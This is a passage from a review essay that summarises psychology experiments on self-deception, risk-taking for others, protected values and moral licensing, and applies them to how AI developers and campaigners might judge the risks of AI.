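When a stranger would bear most of the loss, investors rated success three to four percentage points more likely and invested about 12 percentage points more of their money. Each extra point of optimism was associated with about 1.1 points of extra investment, so optimism accounts for roughly 4 of the 12 points. The other 8 come from the better terms, since a selfish person has reason to gamble more when somebody else covers most of the loss.

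In a further version, investors again lost only a quarter of a failed investment, but nobody lost the rest. They had the same incentive to gamble as when a stranger bore the rest, yet they were no more optimistic than in the basic version. They also invested less than when a stranger stood to lose, so the optimism in that case seems to have outweighed any concern for the stranger. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues conclude that people who impose a risk on others want to think well of themselves, and that believing the risk is small makes this easier.

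The team also tried spreading each loss over all the loss-takers in the session, thinking that investors might then feel less responsible and have less need for optimism. They detected no difference in beliefs or investments. This variation is about as close as the experiment comes to changing the number of people harmed, though the total loss stayed the same and never exceeded a few euros.

The parallel with AI is closest for limited disasters, such as a cyberattack, where the company keeps the profit and strangers bear most of the harm. It is weaker for extinction, which would kill the developers too. A person who believes their work will save billions already has a way to feel good about imposing a risk, so they may have less need to think the risk is small. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, could be an example. The investors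 in Berlin had no such justification, so the experiment can't show whether a noble purpose would have reduced or increased their optimism.

### When there is somebody to persuade

Having to persuade others may change what people privately believe. This could affect AI companies, which have to convince investors, recruits and governments that they can be trusted, and campaigners, who have to convince the public that the companies are untrustworthy. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017), 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn 15 euros by convincing an interviewer, face to face, that they were in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two, with a payment rule that rewarded honesty.

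The true average had to be 50 percent. People who didn't know about the interviews said 57.8 percent on average, and those who did said 62.0 percent. That difference was barely statistically significant, which makes the replication important. With 400 new participants, the averages were 54.4 and 60.8 percent.

All participants received a hint about their result that was right only three times in four, so some became more confident by luck. Interviewers rated these participants higher. Each extra point of confidence raised the rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points, partly because confident people made bolder claims and partly, it seems, because of how they came across. People who believed that confidence helps in an interview deceived themselves more, which fits the idea that self-deception serves to persuade.

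*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) examined beliefs on public questions, to which findings from an intelligence test might not apply. The study took place at international debating competitions, where the organizers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion. The debaters came to believe factual claims that favored their side and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy didn't remove them.

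Of the experiments with money and beliefs, the debating experiments give the clearest prediction of which way beliefs will shift. Arguing that a company is safe should lower a person's private estimate of the danger, and arguing that it is reckless should raise it. The debaters were assigned sides at random, so the difference can't come from people choosing the side they already believed. Two people who started with the same view of AI could come to disagree after a few years in jobs that require them to argue opposite sides.

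Repeating a sales pitch can change the speaker's own beliefs, which makes survey results harder to interpret. A founder who tells audiences every week that her company will save humanity may come to believe it, and may also come to believe that the company's systems are safe. A survey would then find that people with a strong sense of mission see less risk, even if the sales pitch caused both beliefs and the sense of mission had no effect on the risk estimate.

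### Choosing for other people

Most experiments on choosing for others tell participants the odds. In a typical one, participants choose between a sure £20 and a 20 percent chance of £100, first for themselves and then for a stranger. Because they don't have to estimate the probability, their choices reveal how much risk they will accept. These experiments can show whether responsibility makes people bolder or more cautious, but not whether it makes them misjudge a danger.

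*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Positive values in the table mean people took more risk for others than for themselves.

| Type of decision | Studies | Average difference (g) | Choices for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | 0.01 | about the same |
| Relationships | 8 | 0.57 | riskier |
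| Medicine | 11 | −0.30 | more cautious |
| Money | 31 | 0.04 | about the same |

The average difference between the risks people take for others and for themselves is close to zero, partly because decisions about relationships and medicine show opposite effects. People advise a friend in a hypothetical story to ask for a date when they wouldn't ask for one themselves, but they choose safer treatments for a patient or a child than for themselves. The estimate for relationships is less reliable than it looks because all of those studies used or adapted one set of scenarios. In decisions about money, people took less risk for others than for themselves when the options were described as losses, and perhaps slightly more when they were described as gains.

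One explanation is that people choose for others what they think others would approve of, such as daring in romance and caution in medicine. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) extended this idea to physical safety, where it predicts that people will be more cautious for others than for themselves. Applied to AI, it suggests that a developer surrounded by people who admire speed would accept more risk for humanity than one surrounded by people who admire restraint, even if both believed equally strongly that humanity's fate depended on them.

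Another review, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found that overall, people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves (d = 0.10). Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025) reports that in the same review, people took much less risk for others when decisions were hypothetical and the stakes were high (between −0.66 and −0.78). That would suggest that responsibility makes people much more careful when a lot is at stake.

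Mayiwar's own results make this doubtful. He ran four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, municipal leaders and hospital managers. Most of the scenarios came from the participants' own work, such as pension investments for the advisers and layoffs for the managers. The samples were large enough to detect effects half the size of those in the earlier high-stakes studies, yet choices for others did not differ consistently from choices for oneself. The professionals did take more risk when the options were worded as losses, as people did in the disease problem with 600 lives, despite their daily responsibility for others.

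Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney suspected that people showed no extra caution with others' money because the sums were small. In the first experiment in *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money*, 120 people chose between sure and risky amounts, which went up to £100 for half of them and up to an imaginary £1,000,000 for the other half. In the second, 276 people chose between amounts of up to £10 or up to £50, and a few of the choices affected real bonuses.

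In the two experiments combined, participants took more risk for others than for themselves when the amounts were large (d = 0.27) and the same risk when they were small. The sure option always equaled the average payout of the risky one, so taking more risk was not a miscalculation. The finding counts against the idea that people automatically become more careful when a lot depends on them. But the effect was modest and came from an online task where the other person was a stranger, and most participants could hardly picture losing a million pounds.

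### Having to answer for the choice

People may behave differently when they will have to explain themselves. In their 2019 review, Batteux and colleagues found too few studies of accountability to combine, but they describe several. In one investment task, people took less risk for others than for themselves when the recipient would learn what they had chosen. In another, people took more risk with others' money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when they were accountable. Batteux and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors choose more conservative treatments for patients than for themselves because they fear legal trouble.

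Accountability can make people more cautious, but caution isn't the same as good judgment. A doctor who avoids a risky operation because she might be sued is responding to a risk to herself, and the patient may be worse off.

Accountability doesn't always make people more cautious. In *Risk-taking for others under accountability*, Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2012) had participants make choices that affected both themselves and a passive recipient. Those who had to justify their choices showed less loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. For example, a loss-averse person might refuse a coin flip that wins €12 or loses €10, but someone who has to defend the refusal may notice that the flip is favorable and accept it. Choosing for others can also reduce loss aversion when no justification is required. In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, a large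 experiment with randomly selected Danes, people took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, and the same risk when they weren't.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the gamble. A person who stops overweighting small losses will make better investments on average. But when extinction is a possible outcome, reluctance to gamble can be entirely reasonable, as Jones's calculations show, and losing it would be harmful. Accountability also works by making people expect blame. A company can expect blame for a data leak or a chatbot that harms a child, but not for an extinction, because nobody would be left to blame it.

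### From sums of money to billions of lives

In the first Amsterdam experiment, confidence rose by about two percentage points per euro. That rate can't hold for larger sums, because a prize of 12.50 euros would take a person from 75 percent confidence to complete certainty. The experiment with 10 cents and 1 euro suggests that the effect levels off early, since the switch from loss to gain mattered more than the tenfold difference in the sum. If that pattern held for lives, whether people see their work as bringing a great benefit or preventing a disaster would matter more than whether they think of a million people or eight billion. This is a guess based on experiments with small sums of money.

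Batteux and colleagues found no difference between real and imaginary payouts, so using hypothetical stakes is less of a problem than it seems in experiments about money. The finding is little help for experiments about lives, because the payouts were small and a participant can imagine winning £20 quite accurately, while nobody can imagine the deaths of eight billion people that well.

Medical decisions are closer to the case in question because someone may die, and they show the clearest extra caution. But in the medical studies that the 2019 review combined, the decision always affected one individual, usually somebody close to the decision-maker. Across all types of decision, people choosing for a group took slightly less risk than people choosing for a single stranger (a difference of −0.15). The margin of error runs from −0.54 to 0.24, so the true effect could be much more caution or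 slightly more risk-taking.

Experiments that vary the number of lives mostly come from research on quantity insensitivity, and they tend to measure how much people value a rescue, not how likely they think a disaster is. The disease problem keeps the number at 600 and changes only the wording. To test risk judgment, a researcher could keep the Amsterdam task but replace the euro with a donation to a charity that prevents deaths, large enough to save one life for some participants and a hundred for others. Real lives would depend on the answers, and because both groups would see the same evidence, any difference in their confidence would come from the number of lives at stake.

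## Experiments on values people refuse to trade

A researcher who varies a payment or a donation assumes that people will trade what is at stake for other things at some rate. But many people say there are trades they would never make, such as a human life for money. Psychologists call something a protected value, or a sacred value, when a person says it must not be traded for anything else, however large the benefit. Somebody who believes that humanity's survival depends on them may see survival this way.

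A developer who holds such a value might refuse to take even the smallest risk with humanity's survival, or might feel obliged to secure it by any means, possibly including risky ones. Experiments give some support to both predictions, but most of them were about fish, forests or famine victims.

### Rules about actions

Baron and Spranca proposed in *Protected Values* (1997) that these values are rules about what one may do, rather than measures of how bad an outcome is. In the usual questionnaire, respondents consider an action, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. They can answer that they don't object to it, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Anyone who gives the last answer is counted as having a protected value for fish species.

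If the value is a rule about actions, we should expect people to show quantity insensitivity, judging a harm about the same regardless of its amount, because clearing one acre of old forest breaks the rule just as clearing five does. We should also expect omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts worse than equally harmful failures to act, because a rule against destroying species doesn't forbid letting them die out.

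People with protected values should also care about their own part in a harm, even when it makes no difference. Baron and Spranca asked some participants whether it is wrong to buy a share in an offending company when another buyer would otherwise take it and the price wouldn't change. People with a protected value for forests tend to think it is wrong to buy into a company that destroys them. Anyone who felt this way about AI would not be persuaded by Amodei's argument that if one company doesn't build it, others will.

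In five experiments, Baron and Spranca found that these tendencies went together with refusing to trade. Lim and Baron later found the same pattern among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and thought that neither posturing nor strength of feeling alone explained it.

### Opening the dam

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked people to compare an action and an omission with the same intentions, motives and consequences. People often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the harmful action. These ratings were associated with the view that an omission doesn't cause the outcome.

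*Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports three experiments that connected this tendency to protected values. In one problem, a dam threatened 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the changed water level would wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants said whether they would open the dam, then gave the largest number of species they would be willing to lose by opening it. Someone who wanted as many species as possible to survive would accept a loss of up to 19. Some participants wouldn't accept the loss of even one, although all 20 would then die out. People with a protected value for species gave lower limits than people without one.

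Ritov and Baron also found that some people were more willing to sacrifice such a value to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain. By analogy, a developer might accept a risk to humanity from a system that she thinks will prevent a worse disaster, but refuse the same risk from a system that would make people richer.

Studies have repeatedly found a link between protected values and omission bias, though it can be weak. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) found it among 63 people, with an average correlation of −0.18 between holding a protected value and the limit a person gave (−1 would be a perfect link and 0 none). *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (Baron and Ritov, 2009) also found it. Jonathan Baron co-wrote all these papers, so it helps that a separate group at Northwestern University got the same result with his method.

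But the Northwestern group also asked people to explain their answers, and few mentioned a rule against causing harm. In one problem, a logging company offers to give up 1,000 square miles of old forest in exchange for 100 square miles of a national park. Some participants refused because the park might have historical or sentimental value, or because they felt a duty to defend national parks against loggers. These participants didn't see the two forests as alike, so their refusals don't show insensitivity to the difference between 100 and 1,000 square miles.

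### The famine convoy

Bartels and Medin of Northwestern suspected in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* (2007) that the insensitivity depended on how the question was asked. Their study used the dam, the forest and a problem about human lives. In that problem, a convoy of food trucks is heading for a refugee camp during a famine when you learn that a second camp has even more refugees. If you redirect the convoy, you will save 1,000 people, but 100 in the first camp will die.

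Half of the 74 students answered in the format Ritov and Baron used. They said whether they would redirect the convoy, then named the largest number of deaths in the first camp that they would accept. Their score was this number divided by the 1,000 deaths that doing nothing would cause, so a student who would accept 50 deaths scored 0.05. The other half answered yes or no to redirecting the convoy if it would cause 100, 300, 500, 700 or 900 deaths. Their score was based on the highest number they accepted, so a student who said yes up to 500 and no above that scored 0.5.

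Students with protected values scored lower than the rest with the first method, as in the earlier studies, but higher with the second. The more of the three relevant values a student held, the lower the average score with the first method (a correlation of −0.57) and the higher with the second (0.38). Bartels and Medin think the first method draws attention to whether one may cause the harm at all, while the second, which lists five death tolls, suggests that some trade is expected and draws attention to the result. They compare this to an owner's attachment to a family heirloom. She may be unwilling to sell it at any price, but if she decides to sell, the same attachment makes her hold out for the best offer.

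The evidence is weakest for the convoy scenario. The scores differed in the expected directions, but the difference was not statistically reliable with either method, because so many students had a protected value for human life that few were left for comparison. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes mainly from the fish and tree scenarios.

A high score on the second method is also ambiguous. A student who counts lives says yes at every level, because even 900 deaths are fewer than 1,000. A student who feels that one must always help the larger camp also says yes at every level. Both score 0.9, although the second student ignores quantity. Baron raised this objection, and Bartels and Medin mention it in a footnote. Adding a version in which redirecting the convoy causes 1,100 deaths would separate the two students, since only the second would still say yes.

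Other experiments also suggest that presentation matters a great deal. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules influenced people's approval of a harmful decision when they judged it by itself. When they judged both available choices side by side, their approval depended on the total harm rather than on whether the harm was done or allowed. In *Attending to Moral Values*, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues report an experiment with nine dilemmas in which a harmful act brings about a greater good. Reading versions with a very large benefit made people less willing to approve the act later, when the benefit was ordinary.

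People can also neglect numbers when they haven't refused any trade. Iliev and colleagues cite surveys in which people would pay no more to save all the lakes in Ontario than to save one. In another of Bartels's experiments, participants chose between saving 225 of the 300 people expected to die in one city and 230 of the 920 expected to die in another. Nearly half chose to save the 225, a larger share but a smaller number. If shares matter this much, extinction may weigh heavily on people more because it would kill everyone than because it would kill eight billion.

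### A duty to act

The dam problem is skewed toward finding a bias against acting, because almost any likely answer counts either as neutral or as that bias. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values*, tried to correct this by adapting the problem in which a disease threatens 600 people, so that participants chose between acting and doing nothing. For example, a plan might save 200 people for certain, while doing nothing leaves a one-third chance that everyone survives and a two-thirds chance that nobody does. On average, both options save 200. Acting was the certain option for some participants and the gamble for others, and the wording described either gains or losses.

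The 78 students read four such problems, about pollution, carbon emissions, genetically engineered crops and contaminated drinking water. Those with three or four protected values chose to act 66 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for those with one or none. They also cited a duty to act more often when explaining their choices, but they mentioned prohibitions no more often than the others did.

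The wording strongly affected students with few protected values. When it described gains, they chose to act 69 percent of the time if acting was safe, but only 13 percent if acting was a gamble. When it described losses, they chose to act 31 percent of the time if acting was safe and 69 percent if it was a gamble. Students with many protected values chose to act between 56 and 80 percent of the time in all four versions, and the wording made no reliable difference.

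This is one of the few results in which a moral commitment seems to protect people from a bias. A simple explanation is that someone who has already decided they must act has little reason to study how the outcomes are worded. Only 21 students had few protected values, about five for each version of the problems, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

Tanner and Medin also measured protected values differently. They asked whether people should do something "no matter how small the benefits," whereas researchers usually ask whether causing a harm is unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. It isn't very surprising that people who say one must act choose to act, or that people who say one must never cause a harm refuse to cause it. The two groups of researchers may have identified different people, or the same people thinking about different rules.

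Baron and Ritov argue that absolute rules against failing to act are rare, because there would be no limit to what they required people to do. In an example adapted from Iliev and colleagues, a parent who placed infinite value on a child's safety would have to break into a closed drugstore for a thermometer to check for a fever. The argument is convincing for everyday duties, which compete with one another. It is weaker for someone who sees one overriding threat and thinks few others can stop it, because that person has only one such rule to follow.

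### When the risk is small

If people really placed infinite value on something, the size of a risk to it would make no difference, since even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Baron and Leshner tested this by having 49 participants act as government regulators of an imaginary genetically engineered wheat. Its possible benefits ranged from cheaper wheat in the United States to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Its possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one in a million people who ate it to the extinction of several wild species.

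Some participants said of a particular harm that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm at all, or not even then, which Baron and Leshner counted as a protected value. Here is how often people still approved the wheat when the benefit was certain:

| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
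| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with a protected value were much more cautious, but at the lowest risk they still approved the wheat 43 percent of the time, just before or after saying that no harm was acceptable. Even for the stomach ache, 11 percent of answers met the definition of a protected value, so the questionnaire evidently counts some opinions that people hold quite lightly as protected values.

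Another experiment varied both the probability of harm and its amount, for example from 1 to 125 extinctions. Participants became less willing to allow the harm as it grew. Those with protected values responded to the amount about as much as those without, which is hard to reconcile with quantity insensitivity.

Asking people for exceptions also weakens these values. When Baron and Leshner had people look for benefits that might justify certain forbidden actions, the share of those actions covered by protected values fell from 48 to 34 percent. The share did not change for other actions. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held." Bartels found that people's answers also changed without a challenge. When he asked the same people 23 such questions twice in one academic term, the average correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.35.

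People may protect humanity's survival more firmly than they protect fish. But if they treat the two alike, a developer who says that no risk of extinction is acceptable would still approve a release that she thinks carries a one-in-a-million risk, and perhaps a one-in-a-thousand risk. Small risks add up, as Baron and Leshner point out about repeated decisions and Häggström about AI releases. Over many releases, the developer could end up accepting a total risk that she would have refused if offered it all at once.

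### Two people who protect humanity

Suppose two developers both regard humanity's survival as a protected value and agree on the odds. Launching their system carries a 2 percent risk of extinction, and holding back carries a 3 percent risk because a less careful rival would launch instead. The developer whose rule is never to risk causing extinction holds back. The one who feels a duty to prevent extinction launches, which maximizes expected value because it gives everyone the better chance of surviving. The two differ in which risks they feel responsible for. If the figures were swapped, both would hold back, so they disagree only when acting appears to lower the total risk. Companies that want to reach powerful AI first tend to believe that their doing so would lower it.

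The same duty could make a campaigner willing to break the law to stop a company. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, a more recent article, describes research in which people who called a value non-negotiable were more likely to endorse extreme acts in its defense, including dying for it, letting their families suffer and killing civilians. This fits the idea of a duty that overrides other concerns, but people may not do what they endorse on a questionnaire, and strong feelings could explain both why they called the value non-negotiable and why they endorsed the acts. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a recent review, cites two brain-imaging studies of people chosen for their extreme views. Areas linked to weighing costs and benefits were less active when participants said they would fight and die for sacred values. Neither publication repeats the dam or convoy experiments, so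 they don't show which of the two rules people are more likely to follow.

The experiments suggest that a company could get different answers from the same staff depending on how it asks about risk. Asking whether a release with a 2 percent risk is acceptable invites people to think about the harm they would cause. If the company instead asks them to choose among three release dates and lists the total risk for each, they are more likely to compare outcomes.

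### From refusing a trade to misjudging a danger

In nearly all these experiments, the researcher supplied the numbers, so a student's refusal to redirect the convoy can't show that protected values distort estimates of risk. A few experiments come closer to showing this, because they asked people what they believed or gave them statistics they might not want to use.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how people react to what he calls taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money. Iliev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tetlock and his coauthors told people about a hospital administrator who could save either the life of a boy named Johnny or $1 million for the hospital. People disliked an administrator who chose the money, and disliked him more if he had thought about it for a long time. When he had to choose between the lives of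 two boys, they preferred him to take his time. People who had only been asked to consider a forbidden trade later became more willing to sign up as organ donors, as if to make amends.

An AI company that published the extinction risk it would accept in return for curing cancer might provoke similar outrage. Its leaders could avoid this by never working out the figure, but then nobody could check it. Tetlock also found that explanation can reduce outrage. He told opponents of a market in human organs that it would operate only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from pressure to sell them. Forty percent of them changed their minds.

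His group also studied forbidden base rates, which are statistics that people refuse to use on moral grounds. Participants used risk figures to set insurance premiums for different areas, and some then learned that the areas with high premiums had mostly Black residents. After learning this, liberals cut their average price by $190 and everyone else cut theirs by $22. Yet liberals were no more likely than others to dispute the statistics. They thought it would be wrong to charge by area even if the figures were true and doing so was the most profitable choice. Their moral objection changed the prices they set but apparently not their estimates of the risk.

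In another of the group's experiments, devout Christians and other students judged statements about how the life of Jesus might have gone differently, for example that he would have had a very different personality if Joseph had left Mary. The devout found these claims much harder to accept than the others did, although they had no special objection to the same reasoning about ordinary people. This could be called a distortion, but it also follows from their other beliefs, since chance could not have changed the life of Jesus if God planned it. A developer who is convinced that her company is destined to save humanity might, for a similar reason, reject an account of how it could fail.

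Protected values lead to wrong estimates most directly through wishful thinking. Baron and Spranca predicted that people who can't bear to trade a value away would persuade themselves that they don't have to, and they found that this denial was associated with refusing to trade. Baron and Leshner later had 52 people imagine being president and choosing which of two government programs to cut. When both programs served protected values, people said in 23 percent of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 percent when neither did. They may have been partly right, since some conflicts are rarer than others.

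A developer who thinks that AI will save billions of lives and that nobody may gamble with humanity's survival would find it comfortable to believe that her company can move fast and be safe. A campaigner who wants to halt AI would find it just as comfortable to believe that a long pause would lead to few deaths. Baron and Leshner suggest that people can also avoid the conflict by treating very low probabilities as zero. A person who did that would have changed her estimate of the danger to keep her rule.

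## Experiments on whether good deeds license bad ones

Salvation framing includes the belief that one is good, and people who are sure of their own goodness may allow themselves more than others do. Psychologists call it moral licensing when someone behaves worse after doing something good or getting credit for it. For example, a developer who has spent years trying to protect humanity might skip a safety test that she would have insisted on at an ordinary software company. The evidence for moral licensing looked solid ten years ago but is now much weaker, except possibly for people who know that others are watching them.

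### Credit and credentials

The psychologists Monin and Miller published the classic experiments in 2001. In one, participants who first had the chance to pick a Black applicant for a job were more likely than other participants to recommend a white applicant for a second job. A similar pattern appeared with female and male applicants.

In *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, Ong and colleagues describe two explanations for such results. One is that good deeds earn moral credit, like deposits in a bank account. The participant senses that her second choice is a little unfair, but feels that her earlier good deed entitles her to make it. The other is that good deeds serve as credentials, which change how the later act looks. She has shown that she isn't prejudiced, so her preference for the white applicant seems to have been about the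 job.

The two explanations differ in whether the developer misjudges the risk. A developer who uses moral credit knows that skipping the test leaves a danger but skips it anyway, so her precautions get worse while her estimate of the risk stays accurate. A developer who relies on her credentials may reason that a careful person like her would never skip a test that mattered, so this one can't have mattered. Her opinion of herself has then distorted her judgment, and she underestimates the risk.

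If credentials are the explanation, licensing should be stronger when the later act is easy to explain away, such as choosing between two equally qualified applicants, than when it is not, such as cheating for money. Rotella and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). The average effect was 0.27 for the most ambiguous acts and 0.18 for the clearest ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The test is crude because the team's coders judged how ambiguous each act was, and the participants may have seen it differently.

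### An effect that kept shrinking

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an effect size of d = 0.31. This means that a random person who has just done something good behaves worse than a random person from the comparison group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

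These studies had 81 participants on average. If a researcher splits 81 people into two groups and the true effect is 0.31 standard deviations, the result will be statistically significant less than a third of the time. So if most published studies of this size report a significant effect, many nonsignificant results have probably gone unpublished. Consistent with this, Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

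In a well-known 2009 study, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported that people who wrote a story about themselves using words like "generous" and "fair" then gave less to charity. The effect size was about 0.6, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 105 Dutch students, a related one with 150 more, and both together with 940 Americans online. None showed licensing. Pooling these attempts with the two original studies gave an effect size of 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.20 to 0.35. Roughly half of the participants had ignored the instruction to write about themselves, but there was no licensing among those who followed it either.

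In another of Monin and Miller's experiments, participants who had first rejected openly prejudiced statements were more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. Twenty university laboratories repeated the experiment in a project called Many Labs 3. The effect fell from 0.87 in the original to 0.15, according to Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024). Results also differed between laboratories by more than chance would explain. *Mixture priors for replication studies* (2024), a statistics paper that uses the data as its example, shows a fairly large effect in the expected direction at the University of Toronto and a smaller one in the opposite direction at Ashland University.

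The experiment with two job openings replicated less well. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 932 Americans. In the ethnicity scenario, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants were counted. In the gender scenario, it was between −0.38 and −0.50, meaning that people who had first been able to show their good intentions then showed less bias, not more.

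A failed replication is especially telling when it comes from someone who helped establish the effect. Daniel Effron co-wrote a study in which endorsing Barack Obama in 2008 made some Americans more willing to favor white people over Black people. Giurge, Lin and Effron later tested whether endorsing a woman for president would similarly lead Democrats to favor men. *Moral credentials and the 2020 democratic presidential primary* reports that two large preregistered experiments, the first with 2,143 people, found no evidence that it did.

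### Correcting for the missing studies

Statisticians can try to estimate what the average would have been if researchers had published everything. Kuper and Bott (2019) did this in two ways in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*

The first method assumes that small studies vary more than large ones but should find the same effect on average. If the small studies report bigger effects, the likely reason is that small studies with weaker results went unpublished. The method fits a line through the published results and extends it to an imaginary study so large that it has no sampling error. This gave an effect of −0.05, which is effectively zero. The second method estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published than nonsignificant ones, and gives more weight to the nonsignificant results to compensate. It gave an effect of 0.18.

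Kuper and Bott think the lower figure may be too low and the higher one too high, which leaves a range from no effect to a little over half the 2015 estimate.

Ferguson and colleagues raise a different objection, that the earlier meta-analyses included only studies whose authors predicted licensing. This left out a large body of work where doing good leads people to do more good, a pattern psychologists call moral consistency. In one such experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

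Ferguson and colleagues therefore combined 217 effects from 31,242 people, regardless of what the original researchers had expected. Licensing was reliable only in studies where the later behavior was itself bad, such as cheating, and not in studies where people could merely do less good, such as giving less to charity. Its effect in the first group was 0.25. Consistency was reliable only in studies like the one on blood donation, where a small request for help comes before a larger one. Its effect there was 0.44, stronger than that of licensing.

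This makes it hard to apply the meta-analysis to a developer who skips a safety test. Some licensing is plausible if skipping the test is a bad act, but there is little reason to expect any if it is only a failure to do something good. A second analysis by the same team found that people who had just behaved badly tended to make up for it with good behavior (0.27), so a developer who feels guilty about building something dangerous might become more careful.

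### A random sample of the literature

Twenty-two students in a doctoral seminar at Berkeley each repeated a randomly chosen experiment on moral licensing. Random selection avoided replicators' tendency to pick famous studies, which may be unusually good or bad. The project started with 224 articles and kept about 110 experiments that could be run online. The replications usually had two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues describe the project in *Moral Licensing*, a set of slides from 2024, and no journal article appears to have followed.

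| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No effect | 24% | 72% |

The replications covered 25 findings, so 8 percent is two, and one of those was only marginally significant. Donnelly and colleagues also calculated that if the true effects are as small as those in the replications, the typical original study had an 11 percent chance of detecting one.

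In the one clear success, people who earned their income through a platform with a social purpose reported less of it for tax. This later behavior was dishonest, which fits the pattern that Ferguson and colleagues found. But with 25 findings, one or two significant results could also occur by chance.

### When somebody is watching

All the replications in the Berkeley project took place online, where nobody sees the participant. Rotella and colleagues think this is why many of them failed. In their view, licensing is mostly about reputation. Building a good name takes more effort than keeping one, so people who have just impressed somebody can relax a little in front of that person.

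To test this, Rotella and colleagues collected 155 effects from 21,770 people and had coders rate how closely others could observe the participants. In the strictest category, participants gave their answers directly to the experimenter or knew that somebody would see them. The coders had enough information to classify 119 of the effects:

| Observation | Effects | Participants | Average effect (g) | Corrected for publication bias |
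|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | about 0 |
| Some, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Publication bias was severe overall, with an average effect of 0.26 in published experiments and 0.02 in unpublished ones. After correction for this bias, the evidence leaned slightly against licensing when participants were unobserved. When they were observed, the data were about nine times more likely if licensing was real than if it wasn't.

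The result for observed participants comes from 546 people, fewer than took part in the single replication by Xiao and colleagues. The corrected estimate could be anything from 0 to 0.79. The original researchers didn't randomly assign participants to be watched in these studies, so the experiments with an audience may have differed from the rest in other ways. Rotella and colleagues accept that only large preregistered experiments could show that observation causes the difference.

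Online testing doesn't explain all the failed replications either. Many Labs 3 ran in university laboratories, as did two of the three attempts by Blanken and colleagues, though their students filled in questionnaires at separate desks or in cubicles. Other people were nearby, but no one observed the participants directly, so these studies leave the hypothesis about explicit observation mostly untested.

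If the reputation account is right, moral licensing has more to do with what AI companies show the public than with what their staff believe, because a person can rely on her good reputation without changing her private estimate of the danger. A company known for caution could publish a thin safety report and lose less trust than an unknown competitor would, which is a reason for outsiders to check the reports of well-regarded companies too.

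### Employers that do good

Most licensing experiments last a few minutes and involve a good deed that the participant has just done, recalled or imagined. A mission is different because people share it with an employer and work toward it for years. A few experiments on corporate social responsibility (a company's spending on good causes) come closer to that situation.

List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, posed as an employer on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They paid workers to transcribe text, usually for $1.20, with a tenth paid in advance. A worker could take the advance and never finish the job. Some workers read that the firm gave the equivalent of 5 percent of its wage bill to UNICEF education programs. Others read the same message with the words "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project" added.

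List and Momeni expected the donation to pull workers in two directions, which they expressed in a formula for a worker's well-being (U):

U = W − G(X, CSR) + B(X) − A(W, CSR) × X

Here W is the wage, X is how much the worker cheats, and CSR is how much the firm donates. Cheating brings the worker a benefit B and causes guilt G. It also hurts the employer, toward whom the worker feels goodwill A. A donation increases this goodwill, which discourages cheating, but it may also make the worker feel like a good person, so each bit of cheating causes less guilt. If the added goodwill raises the cost of a minute of slacking by the equivalent of 2 cents and the reduced guilt lowers it by 3 cents, the worker will slack more than before.

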